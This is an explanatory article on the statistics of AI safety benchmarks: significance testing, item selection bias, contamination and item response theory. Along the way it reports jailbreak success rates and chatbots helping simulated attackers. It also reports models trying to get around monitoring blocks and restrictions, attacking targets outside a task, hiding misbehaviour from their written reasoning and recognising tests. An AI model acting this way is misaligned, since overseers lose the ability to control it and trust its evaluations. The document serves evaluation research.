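Of the 28 possible pairs of these eight chatbots, eight have a p-value below 0.05 on Fisher's exact test, and all eight involve Claude or Gemini. After the Holm correction, only the gap between Claude and Pi remains significant. Claude's lead over Gemini has a p-value of about 0.71. The scores are good evidence that the best chatbot did better than the worst, but they don't establish the order in between.

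The three prompts about each claim may also succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would amount to ten trials, and the gap between Claude and Pi would be roughly one failure against six, with a p-value of 0.06. That is unlikely, because the prompts are different enough. But NewsGuard could have supported its ranking much better by publishing each chatbot's results for the whole year. Monthly audits of this size would total about 360 prompts per chatbot, although the underlying models changed during the year.

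NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later experiment with NewsGuard that used 30 questions about 15 false narratives. One of its main comparisons was between six chatbots as a group and traditional search engines. Pooling the chatbots gives 180 responses and makes the average less dependent on any one product, but the responses still cover only 15 narratives, and a different 15 could change the result considerably.

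### Three safety comparisons in the news

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with requests on subjects including suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful responses in 63 of 120 cases, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) described this as "significantly more harmful responses".

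The totals alone don't show a statistically significant difference. GPT-5 failed on 52.5% of prompts and GPT-4o on 43.3%, a gap of 9 percentage points with a standard error of 6.4, so the p-value is about 0.16. If both models answered the same 120 prompts once each, the exact McNemar p-value could range from 0.001 to 0.35, depending on how many failures they shared. It would be below 0.05 only if GPT-5 also failed on at least 45 of the 52 prompts that GPT-4o failed on.

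The test is still some evidence that GPT-5 was worse on requests of this kind, and is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 being much safer on them. If the true failure rates were 52.5% and 43.3%, an unpaired test would need about 460 prompts per model to detect the difference with 80% power.

CCDH ran a larger test with CNN in November and December 2025, in which researchers posed as users planning violent attacks. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that they analysed 720 responses from ten chatbots across 18 scenarios, or 72 responses per chatbot if evenly divided. According to ASIS International, Perplexity assisted the supposed attacker in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude refused in more than half.

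Perplexity assisted in 72 responses and Meta AI in 70, a difference with a p-value of about 0.50. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large to be chance. Each chatbot gave four responses per scenario, and these may well be correlated. But even if we count the 72 responses as only 18 and assume that Claude assisted in half of them, the p-value is about 0.001, just below the Bonferroni threshold for 45 pairs.

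A test with even fewer prompts can show which of two models is more vulnerable when the gap is large. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench and used an automated jailbreak to attack several models. The attack succeeded on all 50 prompts against DeepSeek R1. SecurityWeek reported that it succeeded on 13 of 50 (26%) against OpenAI's o1 and on between 36% and 96% against the others. If two models were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as that between DeepSeek R1 and o1 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion tests.

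SecurityWeek also noted that DeepSeek R1 was the only model with a 100% attack success rate. That is true of these 50 prompts, but the next most vulnerable model failed on 48 of them. Because DeepSeek R1 failed on every prompt, the two models differed on only two, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.50.

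## How the choice of items biases the result

*Item selection bias* is error caused by how the writers chose the items. Unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink when they add more items by the same method.

Suppose the item writers' method lowers model A's expected failure rate from 7% to 4%. With 300 items, the textbook 95% interval around 4% runs from 1.8% to 6.2%. With 30,000 items, it narrows to 3.8% to 4.2% but is still centered 3 percentage points too low. The typical total error, √(bias² + standard error²), falls only from 3.2 to 3.0 percentage points, because adding items doesn't reduce the bias.

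If the bias is the same for both models, it cancels out when we subtract one failure rate from the other. If the bias differs between them, it can create a gap between two equally safe models or hide a real difference.

### Too many requests of one kind

Suppose 240 of the 300 items are blunt requests for dangerous help and 60 are ambiguous conversations about self-harm. The totals of 12 and 21 failures could then break down like this:

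| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 240 blunt requests | 3 (1.25%) | 18 (7.5%) |
| Failures on 60 ambiguous conversations | 9 (15%) | 3 (5%) |
| Failure rate on the benchmark | 4% | 7% |
| Failure rate if half of all requests are ambiguous | 8.1% | 6.3% |

A fails less often than B only if ambiguous conversations make up less than about 38% of the requests the claim covers. They make up 20% of the benchmark, a share that may just reflect what the writers found easy to write.

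Kaur measured how closely AdvBench and HarmBench resemble ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on meaning, as represented by a small neural network. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the real prompts was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

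Part of this difference is unsurprising, because people ask chatbots about so many different things that a typical real prompt has little in common with most others, whether from a benchmark or from another user. Kaur also calls the two benchmarks partially redundant, which is hard to reconcile with Kaur's finding that they are about as far from each other as from the real prompts.

Ordinary traffic also differs from attack traffic, so these figures don't show how closely the benchmarks match what real attackers send. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

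Different coverage doesn't always change which model looks safer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on AdvBench and on its own, more varied set of about 600 toxic prompts, and the order of the models was nearly identical on both. Llama 3 70B complied with 3.3% of AdvBench and 21.3% of the new set, while a version of GPT-3.5 complied with 12.7% and 37.9%. But these models were far apart, with the worst complying about 30 times as often as the best on AdvBench. Much smaller changes in compliance rates could reverse the order of two models at 4% and 7%.

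### Keeping the items that a model failed

Benchmarks stop being informative once models pass nearly every item. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 70B answers almost all of XSTest's 250 safe prompts properly. Designers often respond by running a large pool of candidate prompts through an existing model and keeping those it fails. (They may also select items for how sharply they separate models or how easily a judge can score the responses, which can cause biases of its own.)

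Suppose instead that models A and B are tested on a pool of 1,000 items, half about weapons and half about fraud. A has a 50% chance of failing each weapons item and a 10% chance of failing each fraud item, and B's chances are reversed. Both fail 30% of the pool on average, so they are equally safe on it.

1. Run A once. It should fail about 250 weapons items and 50 fraud items. Keep these 300 as the benchmark.
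2. Run A on them again. It should fail 250 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 = 130 items, or 43%.
3. Run B on them. It should fail 250 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 = 50 items, or 17%.

The 27-point gap is more than seven standard errors, so B would come out as safer in any significance test. Starting with 10,000 candidates would produce the same gap on 3,000 items and an even smaller p-value.

More generally, let *x*(A) and *x*(B) be the two models' failure rates on an item over many runs, and let *p*(A) and *p*(B) be their averages over the pool. On the items that A failed once, the expected failure rates are

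A: *p*(A) + Var(*x*(A)) / *p*(A),

B: *p*(B) + Cov(*x*(A), *x*(B)) / *p*(A).

The variance in the example is 0.04 and the covariance is −0.04, so A's rate rises by 13 percentage points and B's falls by 13. The selection cannot lower A's expected rate. Its effect on B depends on whether the two models tend to fail the same items. If B shared A's weakness on weapons requests, B would also fail 43% of the items, and the comparison would be fair.

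If the evaluators reuse A's original responses instead of running it again, A's failure rate is 100%, because the set contains only items that A failed. The drop to 43% on a fresh run is *regression to the mean*. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. A developer who compared A's original responses with those of a retrained but equally unsafe version could report that the failure rate had fallen by more than half. A third run of A would also give about 43%, still 13 points above the pool's 30%, because the selected items are harder for A than the pool as a whole.

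*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar error in tests of 11 open models. When researchers try several setups and report the best score, that score is consistently too high.

### Evidence that selection changes rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in language tests before chatbots became common. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered four English-language test sets with each of 18 models. Their method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few such items remain.

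Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the unfiltered sets. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model as it did, and none rose.

Some of the reshuffling was probably noise, because filtering narrowed the scores to a range of about ten points. Filtering also left a larger share of items on which human labellers disagreed, so the comparison relied on the most disputable labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how disputable labels can affect a difficult safety test. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

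OR-Bench, a more direct example from safety testing, counts refusals of harmless requests as failures, as XSTest does. Cui and colleagues produced about 80,000 prompts by using a language model to rewrite toxic prompts as harmless ones and three other models to remove any that were still unsafe. For a smaller set called OR-Bench-Hard-1K, they kept only prompts refused by at least three of a group of large, recent models, then drew a random sample from those.

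| Model | Helped to filter the hard set? | Refusals on the full set | Refusals on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023, first version) | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |

On the full set, this version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly four times as often as Claude 3 Opus, but on the hard set Claude refused more. The order of the three Llama 2 models also reversed, and the one that helped with the filtering went from the lowest refusal rate of the three to the highest. Cui and colleagues suggest that how they built the hard set may be the reason. They identified refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard set. This difference can't explain the reversal, because the two methods gave refusal rates of 88.0% and 88.2% on a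 sample of responses from Claude 3 Opus.

The paper names six models in the filtering group. If there were no others, each item in the hard set needed refusals from at least half the group, so the group's average refusal rate on that set had to be at least 50%. It was 62%. Five of the six models also have results for the full set, where they averaged 6%.

Filtering can affect the results of models that weren't used for it. Claude 3 Haiku wasn't used to select the hard set, yet its refusal rate rose from 20.9% on the full set to 96.2% on the hard set, presumably because it refuses many of the same prompts as the models that were used. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was used in the filtering but refused only 12.7% of the hard set. Within most model families, the models ranked in the same order on both sets. Cui and colleagues describe the rates on the hard set as "amplified" and recommend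 the full set as a better guide to normal use.

The choice of items can also favour a particular model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models that write a test and score the responses tend to rank themselves higher than other models rank them. The main experiments were on translation, so the size of this effect in safety tests is unclear.

### What a stress test can support

A developer might reply that a benchmark of difficult prompts is a stress test, which isn't meant to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, just as a crash test isn't meant to estimate how often cars crash.

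Choosing hard prompts is useful when failures are rare. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of OpenAI's challenging harassment prompts. For conversations that resemble real traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns, or roughly one in 1,800, would potentially violate the harassment policy. A random sample of 300 of these turns would probably contain no failures, so developers would learn nothing about how to fix them. The two rates differ by a factor of about 300, partly because the test prompts are harder and partly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. OpenAI warns that its estimates from representative traffic are experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

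A stress test can show that a model can fail in a particular way, or that a new version handles specific cases its predecessor got wrong. It can also compare two models on the same difficult prompts, as long as neither model, nor a close relative of either, influenced the choice of prompts, but it cannot show how often either model will fail in use.

OpenAI acknowledges this last limit, including for a recent image generator, but comparisons between its own models are harder to interpret. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write jailbreaks that would work on earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI said was expected given how it made the prompts. The results show that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but they exaggerate its advantage against attackers who would adapt to it.

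A fairer method is to give attackers the same number of attempts against each model and let them adjust to its responses. OpenAI also ran a test of this kind, with attackers it had not used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. The choice of prompts therefore can't account for all of Astra's advantage.

### Public items that enter training

Many benchmarks are freely available online, where developers collect training data, so test items can end up in that data. Suppose model A's true failure rate on new items of the same kind is 8%, but training has taught it to respond safely to 150 of the 300 benchmark items every time. We would expect it to fail 12 of the other 150, for a measured failure rate of 4%. A would look safer than model B, whose measured rate of 7% matches its true rate, even though A is slightly less safe.

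Researchers call training on the test items *contamination*. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes this from overtraining, which means concentrating on the subjects a benchmark covers while neglecting others. Searching the training data for copies of the items could reveal contamination but would miss overtraining. Overtraining is also hard to define in safety work, because developers have good reason to teach a model to refuse bomb-making requests. The problem arises when readers assume that the resulting score applies to requests the developers didn't think of.

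A model may also learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur points to attacks that succeed by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur recommends that developers report the gap between the success rates of familiar and new kinds of attack.

It is hard to tell how much exposure affects published safety scores. AdvBench was already public when Cui and colleagues compared it with their new toxic prompts, so exposure could be one reason models did so much better on AdvBench. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of their own set, but the data don't separate the two explanations.

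### Ways to reduce the bias

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish where the candidate prompts came from, how many there were, which models' responses influenced the selection and how many items each rule removed. Kaur also recommends publicly registering the sampling strategy in advance, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.

If the benchmark's mix of topics is wrong, analysts can reweight the results by each category's share of a stated population. Yu and colleagues did this with real conversations, and the last row of the table of blunt and ambiguous requests gives another example. Reweighting increases the sampling error: A's standard error rises from 1.1 points to 2.3, because half the weight now rests on 60 items. B's reweighted rate is 1.9 points lower than A's, but the standard error of that gap is about 2.9 points, so the data no longer show which model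 is safer. Adding ambiguous requests to the benchmark would reduce this error. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request that the benchmark leaves out entirely.

Reweighting can correct for selecting the items a model failed if the developer also keeps a random sample of the items the model passed. In the pool of 1,000, the developer could keep all 300 items that A failed and a random 100 of the 700 that A passed, then count each of those 100 seven times. Fresh runs would then give the correct expected failure rate of 30% for both models.

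Designers can also select items using one set of models and score different ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built shortened safety benchmarks by choosing items using a random 75% of their models and scoring the other 25%, repeating the process with 20 random splits. In a separate check, they used half of their sample to pick the 25 AdvBench items that best separated safer from less safe models. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent ability to separate models under a basic statistical analysis. On HarmBench the figure was 38%. Testing the items only on the models used to select them would have made the items look much better than they were.

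Selecting items with separate models can still bias the comparison if one of the models being compared is closely related to those used for selection. Using a mixed group of models from several developers is safer. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with such a group to avoid unduly penalising one model, though they note that this would still favour items with disputed labels.

Fresh items are the best protection against exposure. OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. In one, a monitoring system had just blocked an action, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs while Astra never did. In the other, the working environment contained a warning or restriction, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The designers may still have had Sol's known faults in mind when they wrote the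 tests.

Fresh items also become public if developers release them, so Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain private sets under controlled access. Running a model on both a public set and a new set written to the same brief would also help estimate the effect of exposure. If model A failed 12 of 300 public items and 24 of 300 new ones, the difference would just reach statistical significance.

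When a developer replaces a benchmark, running both versions for a while keeps old and new scores comparable. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, publishing results on its older standard set beside those on a harder one, where it expected lower scores. It said it would soon stop publishing results on the older set.

### Items that look like tests

Even a well-chosen set of items will give misleading results if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Curated prompts may be easy to recognise because few real conversations consist of a single blunt request for help with a crime.

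*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that six models internally distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, but the probes may be detecting topic or style, and the models may not act on the difference.

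*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates whether a model detects a test from whether detection changes its behavior. According to the study, benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model will behave in use.

Current models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this in 41% of Astra's responses at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. When OpenAI simulated real coding tasks from its own staff, the rate of such mentions was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The reasoning settings and methods may have differed, but the contrast suggests that models mention a possible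 test less often when the test is built from real use.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In a simulated cybersecurity challenge designed by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the test overstates the danger.

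A difference in test awareness between two models could still distort a comparison of them. In the simulated coding tasks, Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 2.8% of cases and Astra's in 9.6%. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags, 34 against 73 in 54,218 tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra's advantage was about the same, at 57%. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness could, particularly since OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal its misbehaviour there.

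## Measuring each item's difficulty and discrimination

A failure rate gives items that nearly every model passes the same weight as items that most models fail. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate properties of the items and the test-takers together from the pattern of responses. Psychologists developed it for exams and questionnaires. In safety testing, the test-takers are AI models and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

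With IRT, an evaluator can see which items help distinguish between models and place models on a common scale even if they answered different items. Both uses depend on assumptions that safety benchmarks only partly meet.

### The two-parameter model

Recent safety studies use a version that gives each AI model one number, its *ability*, which here means its tendency to respond safely. Each item gets two numbers. An item's *difficulty* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely to it. Its *discrimination* is how steeply the chance of a safe response rises with ability around that point.

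In symbols, let θ be the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. Then

*P*(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. On an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 respond safely 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. If *a* were only 0.5, the same models would respond safely 50%, 62% and 73% of the time, so the item would distinguish between them much less clearly.

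### How much one response reveals

Suppose a model answers *n* items that all have the same *a* and *b*. The standard error of its rate of safe responses is √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*), as for any rate. To convert this into a standard error for ability, we need the slope of the curve, which is *aP*(1 − *P*). A small change in ability changes the rate by that many times as much, so we divide by the slope:

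standard error of θ = √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*) / (*aP*(1 − *P*)) = 1 / √(*n* × *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)).

The quantity *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) is the item's *information*. When items differ, we add up their information, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. For a benchmark of 300 items with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the results are:

| Ability | Chance of a safe response | Information per item | Standard error from 300 items | Expected failures |
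|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 150 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 36 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.7 |

The same 300 items measure an average model's ability ten times as precisely as a very safe model's. For a very safe model, with an ability of 3, a large change in ability hardly changes the number of failures.

A model at that level has a 48% chance of passing all 300 items. If it does, its responses set no upper limit on its ability. The software still reports a number because it adds a prior, usually a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With that prior, the model's estimated ability is 2.7. If the prior's standard deviation were 2, the estimate would be 3.3. These estimates imply failure rates of 0.45% and 0.14% on these items, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the prior.

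IRT doesn't add evidence when all the items are alike. If our running example used these 300 items, model A's failure rate of 4% would correspond to an ability of 1.59 and model B's 7% to 1.29. The gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, the same as when we compared the totals.

Harder items add evidence. If the items had a difficulty of 1.5 instead of 0, A would fail about 46% of them and B about 60%. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 180 items per model, compared with about 900 for the gap between 4% and 7%.

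This is a strong argument for writing harder items, but it assumes that easy and hard items measure the same ability. When we split the benchmark into blunt requests and ambiguous conversations about self-harm, A did better on the blunt requests and worse on the conversations. Making the benchmark harder by adding such conversations could reverse the models' ranking.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, describes a similar trade-off in red-teaming. Five experts who each spend ten hours on one category of attack produce harder items, which can distinguish between highly robust models, while a broader effort covers more of the possible attacks.

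Adding up the information also assumes that ability is the only reason a model's results on different items are correlated. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that real benchmarks violate this assumption and applies a correction that reduces the total information. If the 300 items came from templates with a design effect of 2.8, as in the earlier example, the standard error at an ability of 2 would be 0.36 instead of 0.22.

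### Calibrating the items

*Item calibration* means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination from many models' responses. In principle, the software searches for the abilities and item parameters that best fit the whole table of safe and unsafe labels, including any labels the judge got wrong.

An item's average failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty when different models have answered different items. If half of the weakest models fail one item and half of the strongest models fail another, the second item is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore calibrated items on models from every part of the ranking, with a few extra from the top and bottom.

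The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination. Analysts fix the scale by convention, often through the priors, so an ability of 2 can mean different things in different studies. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that item parameters are "specific to the evaluated model population" and not intrinsic properties of the items.

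Once the items have parameters, a model's estimated ability depends on which items it failed as well as how many. The responses affect the estimate only through a weighted sum, in which each safe response is weighted by the item's discrimination. A failure on an item with *a* = 2 therefore counts four times as much as a failure on one with *a* = 0.5, and two models with 12 failures each can get different ability estimates.

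That is an advantage if the weights are right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated eight safety benchmarks in August 2026 and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each one. A standard test rejected the simpler Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, on all eight. But the Rasch model did better on seven of them under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since estimating discrimination adds between 200 and about 1,300 parameters per benchmark and they had only about 170 AI models. Items clearly differ in discrimination, then, but it is harder to say which ones have high discrimination.

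### Safety benchmarks measure more than one ability

The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covers 192 models and 5,255 items. Each model answered each item once at temperature 0, and each benchmark's prescribed judge labelled the responses. The researchers removed items that had no usable responses or on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each AI model up to eight ability estimates.

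If safety were a single trait, a model with high ability on one benchmark would tend to have high ability on the rest. To check this, the researchers ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

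| Factor | Benchmarks | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Refusing harmful requests; answering harmless ones |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Avoiding common falsehoods; refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling risky health questions |

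OR-Bench-Hard is the set of harmless prompts that several earlier models had refused. Ability on it correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more of everything. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

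The evidence for a third factor is weaker. One version of the analysis kept only two factors, and the Bayesian information criterion also selected two in a separate analysis of the individual items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The third factor may also have little to do with safety. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that label responses by searching for set phrases, so their scores may agree partly because of this shared method. That would help explain why AdvBench's blunt requests were grouped under "contextual harm" rather than with HarmBench's.

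Averaging benchmarks that reward refusal with ones that penalize it produces a score that is hard to interpret and hard to estimate. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published, the ranking from 25 well-chosen items correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full set. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing counted as success on all three, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures how readily a model refuses, not how safe it is. Reporting refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately avoids the problem.

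When researchers fit the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, it assumes only that each benchmark measures a single ability, and these results don't rule that out. But HarmBench alone includes requests about copyright, chemical weapons and cybercrime, and Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that models' performance often varies across categories of harm. If A is stricter about weapons and B is stricter about fraud, a single ability score can't describe the difference between them.

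### Separating models near the ceiling

In June 2026, Spagliardi and colleagues published a study of six safety benchmarks, each run on 29 to 82 models. A main finding was that models scoring close to 100% can differ widely in estimated ability. On a set of 1,000 hostile conversations from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with safe-response rates of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of estimated ability.

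The raw scores already separate these two models clearly. One model's rate corresponds to 43 unsafe responses in 1,000 and the other's to one, a gap of more than six standard errors. The models are five units apart in ability because the ability scale works roughly like the logarithm of the odds of a safe response. One model gave about 22 safe responses for each unsafe one, and the other gave 999. On each benchmark, the ranking by ability was nearly the same as the ranking by raw score, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

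The ability scale can make a small sample look more precise than it is. For one failure in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.56%, a thirtyfold range, so the safest models' positions on the scale are very uncertain. The prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would put only about 12% of models above 1.19, but 87% of the models in this group were above it. The prior therefore pulls the estimates for the safest models downwards, and one unit on the scale is not one standard deviation of this group.

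Spagliardi and colleagues are right that a difference between 95.7% and 99.9% matters more than it appears to. Comparing the failure rates, 4.3% and 0.1%, shows this without IRT.

### Short tests, adaptive and fixed

Because items differ in how informative they are, a well-chosen few might do the work of the whole benchmark. *Computerized adaptive testing* chooses them separately for each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied it to tests of general ability, and Spagliardi and colleagues adapted the method for safety:

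1. Start with an estimated ability of 0.
2. Give the model the unused item that has the most information at the current estimate.
3. Label the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the model has answered a set number of items.

A *fixed short test* gives every model the same informative items. It is easier to run and reuse, but some items will be too easy or too hard for a given model.

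To test these methods, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the others, and compared the ten models' rankings on the short test and the full benchmark. They repeated this 70 to 100 times. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items for 0.90 agreement | Approximate size at which random items caught up |
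|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 38 |
| Anthropic's hostile conversations | 1,000 | 51 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 63 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 234 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptive items gave about the same ranking as 5,694. On HarmBench, 17 adaptive items reached an agreement of 0.90, but 17 random items reached 0.92. The adaptive method did worst on SafetyBench, where more than 3,000 adaptive items reached an agreement of only 0.82, while about 556 random items were enough for 0.90. Only 19 of SafetyBench's 29 models were left to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items, so many of the highest discrimination estimates were probably high by chance.

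A short test can also reach agreement of 0.90 by putting a varied group of models in roughly the right order, while still getting every close comparison wrong. If the first and second of ten models swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who tested how closely a short test could reproduce the full score, found a larger benefit on HarmBench, at least for very short tests. With ten adaptive items, the errors on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, they were 4% to 21% lower. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

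The two HarmBench results are compatible because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured errors in scores rather than rankings, and used more than twice as many models and a different selection of HarmBench's items. Both studies also suggest that choosing items carefully helps most when the test has only ten or twenty of them.

### Ranking, reproducing a score and estimating a failure rate

To rank models, evaluators need only items that separate them. The items can be unusual or extreme, as long as they put the models in the right order.

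Reproducing a full benchmark score is harder, because a model's raw failure rate on informative items is very different from its rate on the whole set. An adaptive test keeps choosing items near the model's estimated ability, where the chance of failure is about one half. Models A and B would each fail about half of their items, even though they fail 4% and 7% of the full benchmark, but A's items would be harder. Reporting that A "failed 50% of a safety test" would repeat, in an extreme form, the error of testing a model on items chosen because it fails them.

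To get back to the full benchmark, an analyst can use the estimated ability θ̂ to predict the chance of failure on each of the *n* items, including those the model never saw, and take the average:

predicted failure rate = [ (1 − *P*₁(θ̂)) + (1 − *P*₂(θ̂)) + … + (1 − *P*ₙ(θ̂)) ] / *n*.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead fitted a curve relating the calibration models' short-test results to their full scores. On TruthfulQA, their fixed test had a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for random items. The fixed test can detect a large change during training, but its error is larger than the 3-point gap between A and B.

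To estimate how often a model fails on requests of a certain kind, a random sample of those requests is better than the most discriminating items, because the sample's raw failure rate is an unbiased estimate. A short test that reproduced HarmBench's results perfectly would also reproduce any bias in its choice of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that a reduced test doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

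This difference in aims helps explain why random items catch up. A random subset resembles the full benchmark, so its error keeps shrinking as more items are added. Informative items measure ability precisely, but converting ability to a score adds error that more items may not remove.

Another reason is that a benchmark may have only a few highly discriminating items, as Spagliardi and colleagues found with AIR-Bench. The adaptive method uses these up quickly, while a growing random sample picks up more of them by chance.

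It also helps that the models in these studies vary so much. Fifty random items will nearly always rank a model that fails 10% of the time ahead of one that fails 50% of the time. But the same number of items would give us about two failures for model A and three or four for model B, a difference too small to show which one fails more often.

A single random subset can still give a poor estimate by chance. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared methods of shrinking TruthfulQA. With 2% of the items, random selection was off by 8.3 points on average and an IRT-based method by 6.2, and the errors of random selection varied about three times as much. With 20% of the items, the average errors were nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.3 points, but those of random selection still varied more.

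### Safer models than the calibration set

Calibration is useful only if the item parameters also hold for models that weren't used to estimate them. Most studies check this by splitting their models at random, so the held-out models resemble the ones used for calibration. But developers often need to test a new model that may be safer than any earlier one.

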